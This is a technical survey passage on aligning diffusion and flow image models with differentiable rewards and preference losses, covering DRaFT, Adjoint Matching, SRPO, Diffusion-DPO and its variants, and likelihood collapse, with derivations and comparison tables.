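Backpropagating through the sampler takes a lot of memory because it needs the intermediate results of every network pass. A 50-step sampler needs about 50 times as much memory for these results as a single pass. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) uses two methods to reduce memory use. Gradient checkpointing stores only the noisy image at each step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so there are far fewer parameters to update.

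### DRaFT and the case for truncation

Their method, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), uses this gradient to update the model toward higher reward. On the aesthetic scorer and the 45 animal prompts from the DDPO experiments, DRaFT methods learned more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, which reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward evaluations. Black and colleagues supplied the DDPO results from a new run because their original implementation of this reward had a bug. The comparison covers only one reward and a narrow set of prompts. The DRaFT models also eventually produced nearly identical images, for reasons that later work disputes.

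Clark and colleagues got higher rewards by backpropagating through only the last K denoising steps, a method called DRaFT-K, than by using the full gradient. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with HPSv2, a scorer fitted to people's choices between images, as the reward. The model's score started at 0.270. After 10,000 training steps, it reached 0.303 with all 50 denoising steps in the backward pass, 0.343 with the last 10, 0.350 with the last 5 and 0.347 with only the last one.

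Truncation saves memory and time but biases the gradient, since it ignores how the weights affect the image through the earlier steps. It still performs better, probably because the full gradient explodes. If each step stretched g by 10%, 50 steps would enlarge it 117-fold. Measured gradient norms did grow with K, and beyond K = 30 the gradients were almost at right angles to the one-step gradient. Strictly limiting the gradient's length helped the 50-step version considerably, but it still performed worse than the truncated version.

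Training through only the last step can change more than fine detail. The same weights run at every step, so an update computed at the end alters the whole path. Clark and colleagues checked this by switching on the LoRA weights for only the last part of generation. The images changed substantially only when the tuned weights ran for at least the last 10 to 20 steps.

DRaFT-LV, a low-variance version, computes several reward gradients from each image. It makes copies of the finished image, adds fresh noise to each at the level of the last step, denoises each copy once and sums the gradients. With two copies, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for about 10% more computation, and it reached 0.354 on HPSv2.

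Two other methods from 2023 are close relatives. Reward feedback learning (ReFL), which came with the ImageReward scorer, stops generation at a random late step and estimates the clean image in one jump:

x̂_0 = (x_t − b_t ε_θ(x_t, c, t)) / a_t.

ReFL estimates the final image in one jump from a randomly chosen denoising step, scores this estimate, and backpropagates through that single network pass. If the random step is always the last one, ReFL is the same as DRaFT-1. AlignProp also backpropagates rewards through the sampler. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) places all three among the methods that have difficulty training the early steps. Backpropagating through many steps takes a lot of computation and becomes unstable, while ReFL's one-jump estimate loses accuracy when the image is still very noisy.

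Those comparisons used HPSv2 as both the training reward and the test. When Clark and colleagues trained DRaFT-1 on PickScore instead, its HPSv2 score rose only to 0.288. Much of the gain is therefore specific to the scorer. Training directly on the reward's gradient also makes it easier to exploit the scorer's flaws.

### Adjoint Matching

DRaFT maximizes the reward alone, so its ideal solution is the highest-scoring image for each prompt. The solution to the KL-penalized objective is the reweighted distribution π_opt. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) uses reward gradients to target π_opt.

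They treat tuning as a problem in stochastic optimal control, the theory of steering a random process at the lowest cost. The process is the reference model's random sampler, with average movement d_ref, and the control u is a push added at each step:

x_{t−h} = x_t + [d_ref(x_t, t) + σ_t u(x_t, t)] h + σ_t √h ε.

The objective is

maximize E[ r(c, x_0) − (β/2) ∫ ‖u(x_t, t)‖² dt ].

The cost of pushing is the familiar KL penalty, since the KL divergence between the pushed and unpushed steps is ‖u‖² h / 2.

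But this objective doesn't generally lead to π_opt. Training can change where a given starting noise x_1 leads, but not how often the sampler draws it. For each x_1, the best solution is

p(x_0 | x_1) = p_ref(x_0 | x_1) exp(r(x_0)/β) / Z(x_1),

with a separate normalizer Z(x_1) for every starting point. Noise that usually leads to bad images still gets its full share of the output.

Suppose a sampler has two equally likely starting points. Under the reference model, the first leads to a good image 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, so half of all images are good. If a good image has a reward of 1, a bad one has a reward of 0, and β = 0.5, then 88% of images would be good under π_opt. The control solution produces good images 98.5% of the time from the first starting point and 45% from the second, or 72% overall. If each starting point always led to the same image, as in a deterministic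 sampler, the control solution would leave the reference model unchanged.

The bias disappears if the start carries no information about the end, because Z(x_1) is then the same for every x_1. The sampler must therefore add enough noise to forget where it began. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this a memoryless noise schedule, and for a straight-line flow model it is

σ_t = √(2t / (1 − t)).

The noise follows Flow-GRPO's schedule with a = √2 instead of 0.7, so it is infinite at the start and falls to zero at the end. Other schedules can also make the start and end independent, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only this one lets users switch to a different sampler after tuning, including a deterministic one, and still draw from π_opt. With this schedule, running the sampler backwards gives the ordinary noising process whatever images the model makes, so a tuned model's velocity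 remains correct for its new images. The original random sampler for diffusion models already has this property.

Training then works as follows. The current model generates a path with the memoryless sampler. A backward pass starts with g_0 = ∇r(x_0)/β and carries it towards the noise through the frozen reference model:

g_{t+h} = g_t + h (∂d_ref/∂x_t)ᵀ g_t.

Finally, the network trains by regression at each point on the path:

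L = E Σ ‖ (2/σ_t)(v_ref − v_θ) − σ_t g_t ‖².

For one path, the target velocity is v_ref − (t/(1 − t)) g_t. The sampler moves against the velocity, so the correction pushes the image towards higher reward. The regression treats x_t and g_t as constants, so training never holds more than one network pass in memory for backpropagation.

The vector g_t is a "lean" version of the usual adjoint, a sensitivity calculated backwards in time. The usual adjoint also differentiates through the control and its cost. Those terms average to zero at the optimum, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues drop them, which saves computation and can reduce variance. The update no longer follows the exact gradient of the objective, but its only stationary point is still the optimal control.

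They tuned a flow model that generates 512 by 512 pixel images, using ImageReward as the reward and giving every method about the same training time. ClipScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and diversity is the average distance between images generated for the same prompt. HPSv2 was not used as a training reward. All the results below use deterministic sampling.

| Method | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
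|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.1 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.001 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.00008 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

Adjoint Matching gives a better trade-off between scores and variety than DRaFT-1, and changing β adjusts the balance. At the smaller β, its advantage in variety over DRaFT-40 is within the margin of error. The results also don't show that training reaches π_opt. With β = 0.00008, a lead of 0.001 in ImageReward multiplies an image's relative probability by about 270,000, so π_opt would have almost no variety. The tuned models still had plenty, so they must have stopped far short of it. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues did reach the target distribution in a one-dimensional example, whereas constant noise gave a biased result.

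The backward pass still covers the whole path, which is slow for large models. Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching*, use a deterministic sampler and run the backward pass over only the last few steps. On FLUX.2-Klein, a model with 4 billion parameters, this cut the time per update from 345 seconds to 32 and raised the HPSv2 score from 0.382 to 0.413 after the same number of updates. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic control doesn't exactly produce π_opt, so the guarantee no longer holds, but they accept this to avoid the memoryless schedule's huge early noise.

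They also report more variety than DRaFT-1 and ReFL, but their most varied models had lower rewards. One version with a different penalty on the control matched ReFL's reward (0.470 against 0.466). Its images for a given prompt were about as varied as ReFL's, but it covered more of the reference model's range (0.139 against 0.047).

### One guidance term, two ways to estimate it

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that these methods and policy gradients largely share one regression problem. The score s(x_t) is the direction in which the log-density of noisy images rises fastest, and a network's noise or velocity estimate determines it. For π_opt, the right score is

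s_opt(x_t) = s_ref(x_t) + (1/β) ∇V_t(x_t),

where the value V_t(x_t) summarizes the rewards of the finished images that x_t could become. Every method needs an estimate of the second term, the value guidance, which nobody can compute exactly for a large model.

ReFL, DRaFT and Adjoint Matching estimate it from the reward's gradient. DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO multiply the reward by the noise ε that the sampler added at that step. Stein's identity connects the two, since for Gaussian noise

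E[r ε] = E[∇_ε r].

The estimates have opposite weaknesses. ReFL's gradient has low variance but is badly biased early in generation, because x̂_0 is then a blurred average of many possible images, and the reward of that blur generally differs from the average of the images' rewards. Some methods train an extra network to correct this, but Lee and colleagues found that its corrections were negligible. A policy gradient that follows each path to the finished image is unbiased but especially noisy late in generation. Their proof of this defines the value as the plain average reward, which differs slightly from the V_t in the formula for π_opt. DRaFT-K fits the same scheme, as it uses gradients from finished images in the last K steps and sets the guidance to zero in all earlier steps.

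Based on this comparison, Lee and colleagues simplify the guidance for differentiable rewards. They compute ∇r(x_0) on the finished image and use it directly at noisy steps, skipping the chain of derivatives in between, and they give the early steps more weight. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, the reward rose substantially faster than with earlier methods, and the trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model was competitive.

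The largest reported reduction in training compute comes from a policy gradient method. Lee and colleagues redistributed the sampler's branches among the denoising steps and reached 0.97 on GenEval with an estimated one-fifth of the training compute of TempFlow-GRPO, a branching variant of Flow-GRPO. The factor of five is approximate because they read TempFlow-GRPO's results from a published graph instead of rerunning it.

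### Tuning the full trajectory

Shen and colleagues found another way to train the early steps without a long backward pass. Their method, Direct-Align, generates an image x_0 without gradients and mixes it with noise ε that the training program has chosen and therefore knows. Subtracting all the noise would recover the image exactly. Direct-Align leaves a small share Δ of that job to the network:

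x̂_0 = [x_t − Δ ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − (b_t − Δ) ε] / a_t = x_0 + (Δ/a_t)(ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)).

The result, x̂_0, is the original image x_0 plus a small multiple of the network's error. It stays sharp enough to score even when x_t is almost pure noise, and the backward pass goes through the network only once. Because x̂_0 is close to x_0, the reward gradient is nearly ∇r(x_0), so this is much the same shortcut that Lee and colleagues later adopted.

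Shen and colleagues combined it with a different reward in Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO). The scorer rates each image twice, once with a desired word such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an undesired one. The reward is the difference between the two scores, which cancels some of the scorer's general biases. They tuned FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the scorer. Trained annotators then rated images for 500 prompts.

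| Method | GPU hours | HPSv2.1 | Rated excellent for realism | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 16 | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 24 | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 480 | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 16 | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 5.3 | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

ReFL and DRaFT-LV matched DanceGRPO's score with a small fraction of the computation, which supports the efficiency claim on a much larger model than Clark and colleagues used. But none of the methods trained on the plain score improved the overall human rating, not even Direct-Align, which trains the full trajectory. The rating improved only with SRPO's relative reward, although SRPO's HPSv2.1 score didn't rise. In this experiment, the choice of reward mattered more than which steps received the gradient.

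### Rewards without a gradient

These methods cannot use a reward that returns only a value, such as a direct human rating or a score from a closed commercial model. They also cannot use most exact checks. The number of objects a detector finds and the number of wrong letters on a sign both change in jumps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. GenEval and text rendering, where Flow-GRPO made its largest gains, use rewards of this kind. In robotics, task success depends on the physical world, which backpropagation can't pass through.

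Developers can sometimes substitute a differentiable reward for one that isn't. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) includes methods that train a surrogate network for this purpose. Clark and colleagues replaced object counts with an object detector's confidence scores and rewrote JPEG compression so that gradients could pass through it. Their compression reward was the error after compression at a fixed ratio, whereas DDPO had used the actual file size. Both rewards favor simple images, but they are different objectives, so a substitute adds another gap between the training signal and the intended result.

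## Learning directly from preference pairs without a likelihood

DPO avoids a reward model but needs the likelihoods of whole outputs. In 2023, Wallace and colleagues replaced those likelihoods with denoising errors in Diffusion-DPO, which learns from images that people have already compared. Many later preference losses for diffusion models use most of its derivation but drop one assumption.

### From images to denoising steps

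An image has no convenient likelihood, but a complete path from noise to image does. Diffusion-DPO therefore gives the reward to the path. The reward of an image becomes the average of R(c, path) over the paths that could have produced it, and the KL penalty compares paths too. The optimum has the same form as before:

p_opt(path | c) = p_ref(path | c) exp(R(c, path) / β) / Z(c).

Solving for R and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model cancels Z(c), as it does for language models, and leaves

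L = −E log σ( β E_paths{ log [p_θ(path_w) / p_ref(path_w)] − log [p_θ(path_l) / p_ref(path_l)] } ).

As in DPOK, a penalty on paths can be stricter than one on images.

The inner average is still intractable because it runs over the paths by which the tuned model could have arrived at two particular images, and a sampler that starts from random noise almost never produces a particular image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* describes two further obstacles. The distribution of these paths changes with the weights, which makes the gradient noisy, and every path requires computing hundreds of step densities under both models.

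Jensen's inequality removes the long sums. Both models start from the same noise distribution, so the log-ratio of a path is the sum of the log-ratios of its N steps, or N times the average over a randomly chosen step. The function −log σ is convex, and a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Moving the averages outside gives an upper bound:

L ≤ −E log σ( βN { log [p_θ(x_s^w | x_t^w, c) / p_ref(x_s^w | x_t^w, c)] − log [p_θ(x_s^l | x_t^l, c) / p_ref(x_s^l | x_t^l, c)] } ).

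Training can now sample a single timestep for each pair. But the bound doesn't account for steps offsetting each other. Suppose half the steps favor the preferred image by a margin of 2 and the other half favor the rejected image by 2. The average margin is zero, so the original loss is 0.69, but the bound is 1.13.

The noisy images x_t should still come from the tuned model's own paths to each image, but Diffusion-DPO gets them by adding noise to the finished image, as in pretraining. The two methods would be equivalent if denoising exactly reversed the noising process. This is roughly true for the reference model on images like its training data, but tuning changes the model and not the noising process. The substitution therefore makes the loss an approximation that is no longer a guaranteed bound.

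The remaining terms have a closed form because, given the finished image, the noising process draws x_s from a Gaussian with a known mean. The average log-ratio then depends only on the squared distance between each model's mean and the known mean, which is proportional to the squared error in that model's noise estimate.

### Four denoising errors

Write e_θ(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖² for the tuned model's error on a noisy version of image x, and e_ref(x) for the reference model's error on the same noisy image. The final loss is

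L = −E log σ( βN ω_t { [e_ref(x_w) − e_θ(x_w)] − [e_ref(x_l) − e_θ(x_l)] } ),

where ω_t depends on the noise schedule. Each square bracket is an implicit reward at time t, and it is high when the tuned model denoises the image better than the reference model does. Four network passes replace the four likelihoods in the language-model loss.

For example, let βNω_t be 0.5. If tuning lowers the error on the preferred image by 3 and on the rejected image by 1, the margin is 1, and the model assigns a probability of 73% to the human's choice. If tuning instead raises the error on the preferred image by 1 and on the rejected image by 3, the loss is the same, although the tuned model denoises both images worse. As with advantage weighted matching, a higher error on the rejected image doesn't guarantee a lower likelihood.

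Another simplification, common in practice, is to fold N and ω_t into β, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) do in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*. This discards the exact weight of each time, as Ho and colleagues did in pretraining. β still controls the restraint, but it is no longer the coefficient on the KL divergence in the original objective. The last formula in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* also drops log σ, so pairs that the model already orders correctly affect the update as strongly as pairs it gets wrong.

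Li and colleagues also criticize Diffusion-DPO's objective. They show that, when extended to many samples per prompt, it minimizes a forward KL divergence from the optimal distribution to a version of the model's distribution. This divergence heavily penalizes a model for missing anything the optimum covers, so a network too limited to match the optimum spreads its probability too widely. Their alternative, DMPO, minimizes the reverse divergence, which favors concentrating on the main peak. Its loss is also lowest at a finite margin, log((1 − α)/α) for a small constant α (about 4.6 when α = 0.01), whereas −log σ keeps falling as the margin grows. Both objectives have the same optimum for a perfectly flexible network, so the argument for DMPO depends on how far real networks fall short of that flexibility.

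Diffusion-DPO had an early large-scale use in Stable Diffusion 3. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) applied it to base models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. They trained only LoRA matrices, for 4,000 steps on the smaller model and 2,000 on the larger. In a human study on 128 prompts, raters preferred the tuned models' images to those of the base models.

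### Flow-DPO and the weight of each time

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, carried the loss over to flow models a few months before some of them proposed Flow-GRPO. On the straight path, an error in the velocity causes an error in the noise estimate that is 1 − t times as large. Squaring gives

‖ε − ε_θ‖² = (1 − t)² ‖v − v_θ‖², with v = x_1 − x_0.

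Now write d_θ(x) = ‖v − v_θ(x_t, c, t)‖² for the velocity error. Substitution gives the Flow-DPO loss:

L = −E log σ( (β_t / 2) { [d_ref(x_w) − d_θ(x_w)] − [d_ref(x_l) − d_θ(x_l)] } ), with β_t = β(1 − t)².

This β_t is close to zero near pure noise. At t = 0.9 it is 0.01β, so the difference in velocity errors must be 100 times as large as at t = 0 to produce the same margin. The loss therefore allows large departures from the reference model at high noise. Liu and colleagues found that this led to reward over-optimization and visual artifacts, so they replaced β_t with a constant.

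They tested both versions on a video model and used their own scorer, VideoReward, to label the pairs and judge the results. On one set of prompts, the version with β_t beat the original model on visual quality in 88% of comparisons but matched the prompt better in only 28%. With a constant β, the figures were 91% and 68%. Human raters also preferred the constant-β model to the original.

Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in image models. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, they measured the implicit reward at different times and found it much smaller at high noise, where the image's layout is determined. They corrected this by sampling high-noise times more often and giving them a larger weight. Liu and colleagues' change also strengthens the signal at high noise, because a constant weight on velocity errors is equivalent to a weight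 of 1/(1 − t)² on noise errors.

Kang and colleagues also periodically copy the tuned weights into the reference model so that the model being tuned can explore further. When they did this every 32 iterations without a limit, the model lost its ability to produce plausible images. They therefore stop copying once the reference model's denoising loss has moved too far from the original model's.

### D3PO and preferences over actions

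D3PO, which Yang and colleagues also introduced in 2023, starts from DDPO's decision process and applies the DPO loss to the denoising steps instead of to whole images:

L = −E log σ( β log [p_θ(x_s^w | x_t^w, c) / p_ref(x_s^w | x_t^w, c)] − β log [p_θ(x_s^l | x_t^l, c) / p_ref(x_s^l | x_t^l, c)] ).

D3PO's objective looks like an intermediate line in the derivation of Diffusion-DPO. According to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), the main difference is that D3PO takes its noisy images from the model's own denoising process. The sampler records both denoising paths as it generates the two images, so each step has an exact Gaussian density and there is no need to infer the paths from the finished images.

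D3PO can't use a dataset of finished images, because their paths are missing. It also assumes that if a person prefers one image, every step on its path was better than the corresponding step on the other image's path. Flow-GRPO divides credit among steps in the same crude way.

### Variants that drop an assumption

Diffusion-KTO learns from single images labeled good or bad, such as by a thumbs-up, so it doesn't need pairs. This kind of feedback is easier to collect in products than side-by-side comparisons. The training objective subtracts a baseline from an image's implicit reward, reverses the sign if the image is labeled bad, and passes the result through an S-shaped utility function.

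Margin-aware preference optimization (MaPO) drops the reference model, which saves the memory and computation for a second network but leaves no measure of how far the tuned model has moved from its starting point. MaPO widens the gap between the tuned model's fit to preferred images and its fit to rejected ones, and adds a term that improves its fit to the preferred ones.

DSPO, or direct score preference optimization, avoids using a bound as a stand-in for the likelihood. Pretraining teaches the network the score of noisy images, so DSPO asks what that score would be for preferred images alone. Bayes' rule gives

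∇ log p(x_t | c, preferred) = ∇ log p_ref(x_t | c) + ∇ log p(preferred | x_t, c).

The tuned network learns to match this sum. The sum's second term still has to come from a model of preferences, so DSPO moves the approximation instead of eliminating it.

Step-aware preference optimization (SPO) labels preferences at each denoising step instead of applying one label to all steps. At each step, the sampler draws several candidates from the same noisy image. A preference model trained on noisy images picks the best and worst candidates as a pair, and generation continues from a random candidate. Because the paired images share all earlier steps, the label reflects only what the current step changed. However, SPO requires a learned scorer, which DPO was meant to avoid.

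Kang and colleagues compared several of these losses under the same conditions. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2, a public set of about 900,000 human choices between generated images. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each scorer ranked the tuned model's image above the original model's.

| Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Average |
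|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred images | 80.0 | 84.2 | 59.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 80.4 | 72.0 | 61.0 | 64.4 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 75.2 | 83.4 | 58.5 | 78.7 | 75.1 | 74.2 |
| DSPO | 81.4 | 84.5 | 60.3 | 79.5 | 78.9 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion-DPO with both of Kang's changes | 90.0 | 83.8 | 64.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 78.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images, which ignores the rejected ones, beats Diffusion-DPO on average and nearly ties with DSPO. Small differences mean little here, because the published Diffusion-KTO model averaged 76.5 on the same test, more than two points above Kang and colleagues' own training run. All five scorers are automatic, so the table doesn't establish which images people would prefer.

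### Preferences that go in circles

The Bradley-Terry model assigns each image one hidden reward, so it can't represent cyclic preferences. These can arise even when every rater is consistent. If three people rank three images ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three images the same reward, so it predicts a 50% chance of either image being preferred in every pair.

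Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, replace the reward with a game. Two models each generate an image for the same prompt, and each tries to win the comparison while paying a KL penalty for leaving the reference model. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its strategy. The method, Diff.-NPO, approaches this point by repeatedly training the model against its previous version. Let D_θ = e_θ(x_w) − e_θ(x_l), and define D_ref and D_prev in the same way for the reference model and the previous version. The loss is

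L = −E log σ( −βN ω_t [ D_θ − γ D_ref − (1 − γ) D_prev ] ).

Setting γ = 1 gives Diffusion-DPO on newly generated pairs, and γ = 0 gives pure self-play. The best results came at γ = 0.5. Across five scorers, Diff.-NPO's images beat those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 78.5% of comparisons on average, against 74.8% for online DPO. On the larger SDXL model, the averages were 77.7% for Diff.-NPO and 74.2% for online DPO.

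This is good evidence for including the previous model in the loss, but not for the argument about cycles. Hu and colleagues generated eight images per prompt, ranked them by their average rank across the five scorers, and paired the best with the worst. Averaging puts the images in a single order, so the training labels for a prompt contained no cycles. They also used the same five scorers to evaluate the results.

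### Old pairs and new pairs

Diffusion-DPO usually trains offline, on a fixed set of pairs that other models may have generated. In online training, the current model generates the pairs. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* recommends using pairs from models close to the intended model, because the implicit reward is then more reliable for the images that the tuned model will produce. The noising shortcut should also be more accurate for such images.

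Results from ordinary fine-tuning suggest that offline pairs have a different advantage, which is that they can include images from stronger generators, so a model can learn things it couldn't do before. Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat its original version in 77% of comparisons in Kang and colleagues' test after fine-tuning on preferred images from Pick-a-Pic, which includes such images. In Hu and colleagues' test, it won only 51% after fine-tuning on the best of its own images. Hu and colleagues blame this poor online result on their training images, which they generated in only 10 denoising steps. Their preference losses still improved the model using the same images, since a pair can show which of two flawed outputs is better.

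DPO's average win rate was 75% online in Hu and colleagues' test and 69% offline in Kang and colleagues', but the scorers that judged the online test also supplied its training labels. Human labels are too slow to collect for each new batch, so online training generally reintroduces a reward model. *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025), which describes a large video generator, proposes training a reward model on human labels and periodically updating it with new ones so that it keeps up with the changing generator.

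### How many labels, and how good

Human labels are expensive, and several studies from 2026 test how far developers can cut back. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, start from 5,000 filtered human comparisons, a set that earlier work had found more useful than all of Pick-a-Pic v2. They keep the human labels for a quarter of the pairs and have an AI model label the rest. Their loss corrects the AI's errors:

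The loss L is the loss on all pairs using AI labels, plus the loss on the human-labeled pairs using human labels, minus the loss on those same pairs using AI labels.

The last two terms estimate how much the AI labels distort the loss. If people labeled a random sample of the pairs, the total is correct on average, however accurate the AI is. The correction can be strong. If people label a quarter of the pairs, a pair that the AI marked 0 and a person marked 1 gets an effective target of 4.

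The table shows PickScores after training. Qwen is a vision-language model that agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, agreed on about 50%, no better than chance.

| Labels | Loss | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | DPO | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 5,000 human | DPO | 21.88 | 22.84 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 Qwen | DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 |
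| 1,250 human, 3,750 Qwen | DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 CLIP | DPO | 21.46 | 22.50 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 CLIP | DeDPO | 21.90 | 22.57 |

On SDXL, corrected Qwen labels nearly match a full set of human labels, while corrected CLIP labels add nothing to the human-labeled quarter. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, coin-toss labels appear to help as much as good ones, so something other than the information in the labels must explain that gain. Without the correction, adding more AI labels eventually lowered the score. With about 1,200 human pairs, DPO's score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labeled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000, while Pham and colleagues' corrected version stayed near 21.9.

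Even an accurate preference label can provide little useful training signal. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out that many preferred images in Pick-a-Pic v2 have visible defects or unnatural colors. The label means only that the other image was worse. They built 512 pairs without any human comparisons by taking professional photographs and having a weak image model repaint the most eye-catching part of each. They used the original photograph as the preferred image and the repainted copy as the rejected one.

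On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Chen and colleagues' method raised PickScore from 20.65 to 21.04 with 512 preference pairs, while Diffusion-DPO reached 21.03 with 851,000 human-labeled pairs. This comparison overstates what preference pairs can do, because the method first trains the model to favor real photographs over its own outputs. That stage alone raised the score to 20.87. Diffusion-DPO trained on just the 512 pairs reached 20.74, less than a quarter of the full gain. Chen and colleagues also chose the photographs with the highest PickScores, which favors their method on that measure. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 18 participants in a user study preferred the method's images to the baselines'.

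A single label also doesn't record why an image won. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preference*, worked with painting experts to define 246 pairs of good and bad attributes. They note that both kinds often occur in the same painting. A picture can win for its composition despite poor use of color, and the DPO loss then reinforces both. Their method uses an auxiliary model that has learned the attributes. For each noisy image, this model makes one noise prediction that steers towards the good attributes and another that steers towards the bad. These two predictions replace the preferred and rejected images.

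The right preference label can depend on the user. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 users with different limits on violent, sexual and other sensitive content. For the same prompt, an explicit image is preferred for a user who allows the subject and rejected for a user who bans it. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO would treat these conflicting labels as noise and learn a compromise. Lei and colleagues keep the Diffusion-DPO loss but give both networks a description of the user, so each user has a separate implicit reward.

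## Why a wider preference margin can make outputs worse

A pairwise loss such as Diffusion-DPO's depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected images. The loss can therefore fall while the model gets worse at denoising both images, as long as it gets worse by more on the rejected one.

Suppose the reference model's denoising error is 0.100 on each image in a pair. After tuning, the error rises to 0.110 on the preferred image and 0.150 on the rejected one. The implicit rewards are proportional to −0.010 and −0.050, so the margin is 0.040 in favor of the preferred image. With βNω_t = 50, the scaled margin is 2, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13. A model that instead cut its error on the preferred image to 0.060 and left the rejected one at 0.100 would have the same loss, although it would model the preferred image much better.

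Raising the rejected error is also easier than lowering the preferred error. Lowering the preferred error can add at most 0.100 to this margin, because it can't fall below zero, but the rejected error has no upper limit. The gradient of a squared error also grows with the error, so the training signal from the preferred image weakens as its error falls, while the signal from the rejected image strengthens as its error rises. *PrefPI* (2026) caps the rejected term for this reason in a Diffusion-DPO baseline for policies.

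### Likelihood underdetermination

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this fault likelihood underdetermination. In a language model, adding the same constant to the log-likelihoods of both answers leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The loss also multiplies each update by 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.12 in the example above and approaches zero as the margin grows. Once the margin is large, the loss does almost nothing to bring the likelihoods of the two answers back up.

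Researchers have often seen the likelihoods of both the preferred and the rejected answer fall during DPO, an effect that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls likelihood collapse. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so the lost probability must go to other answers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) warns that these answers can be unlike anything in the training data.

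Guo and colleagues attribute the problem to an incomplete restraint on the model. They split the DPO loss into two terms. One raises or lowers each answer's likelihood according to how often people prefer it, and the other keeps the model near the reference by comparing the implicit rewards of pairs of answers. Ordinary DPO computes the second term only on labeled pairs, which leaves the overall level of those answers' likelihoods undetermined. Computing it over all possible answers determines that level. To make this computationally feasible, they treat all unlabeled answers as a single answer whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labeled ones.

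Diffusion models can't easily use that shortcut because it needs exact probabilities. Their denoising errors also don't add up to a fixed total, so a network can get worse at denoising every image.

Outputs can still get worse when the margin has a target. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) points out that without a target, a single noisy comparison can push down a fairly good image. DMPO, from Li and colleagues, sets one, but it constrains only the difference between the values for the preferred and rejected outputs, so both values can still rise or fall together.

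### Scaling the rejected image's gradient

In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the two errors while tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The margin widened as intended, but both errors rose. In longer runs, HPSv2 and PickScore rose early and then leveled off or fell, and the images developed oversaturated colors and texture artifacts. The preferred error also drifted upward under DMPO.

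The same weights denoise both images, so a change that spoils one can easily spoil the other. Let G_w and G_l be the gradients of the preferred and rejected errors with respect to the weights, and let λ scale the push away from the rejected image. A small training step of size η changes the preferred error by about

−η ( ‖G_w‖² − λ G_w·G_l ).

If G_w·G_l is zero or negative, the step can't raise the preferred error. If it is positive, the step is safe only when

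λ ≤ ‖G_w‖² / (G_w·G_l).

For example, if ‖G_w‖² = 1 and G_w·G_l = 2.5, the limit on λ is 0.4. At λ = 1, the preferred error would rise by 1.5η.

Computing these gradients separately makes a training step 72% slower. Diffusion-SDPO instead uses g_w and g_l, the errors in the two noise predictions, which training computes anyway:

λ_safe = (1 − μ) ‖g_w‖² / (g_w·g_l).

It clips the result to between 0 and 1, and uses 1 when g_w·g_l isn't positive. The constant μ is a safety margin that compensates for ignoring how the weights affect the two predictions. This version adds almost no training time and gave nearly the same PickScore as using the exact gradients (21.74 versus 21.76).

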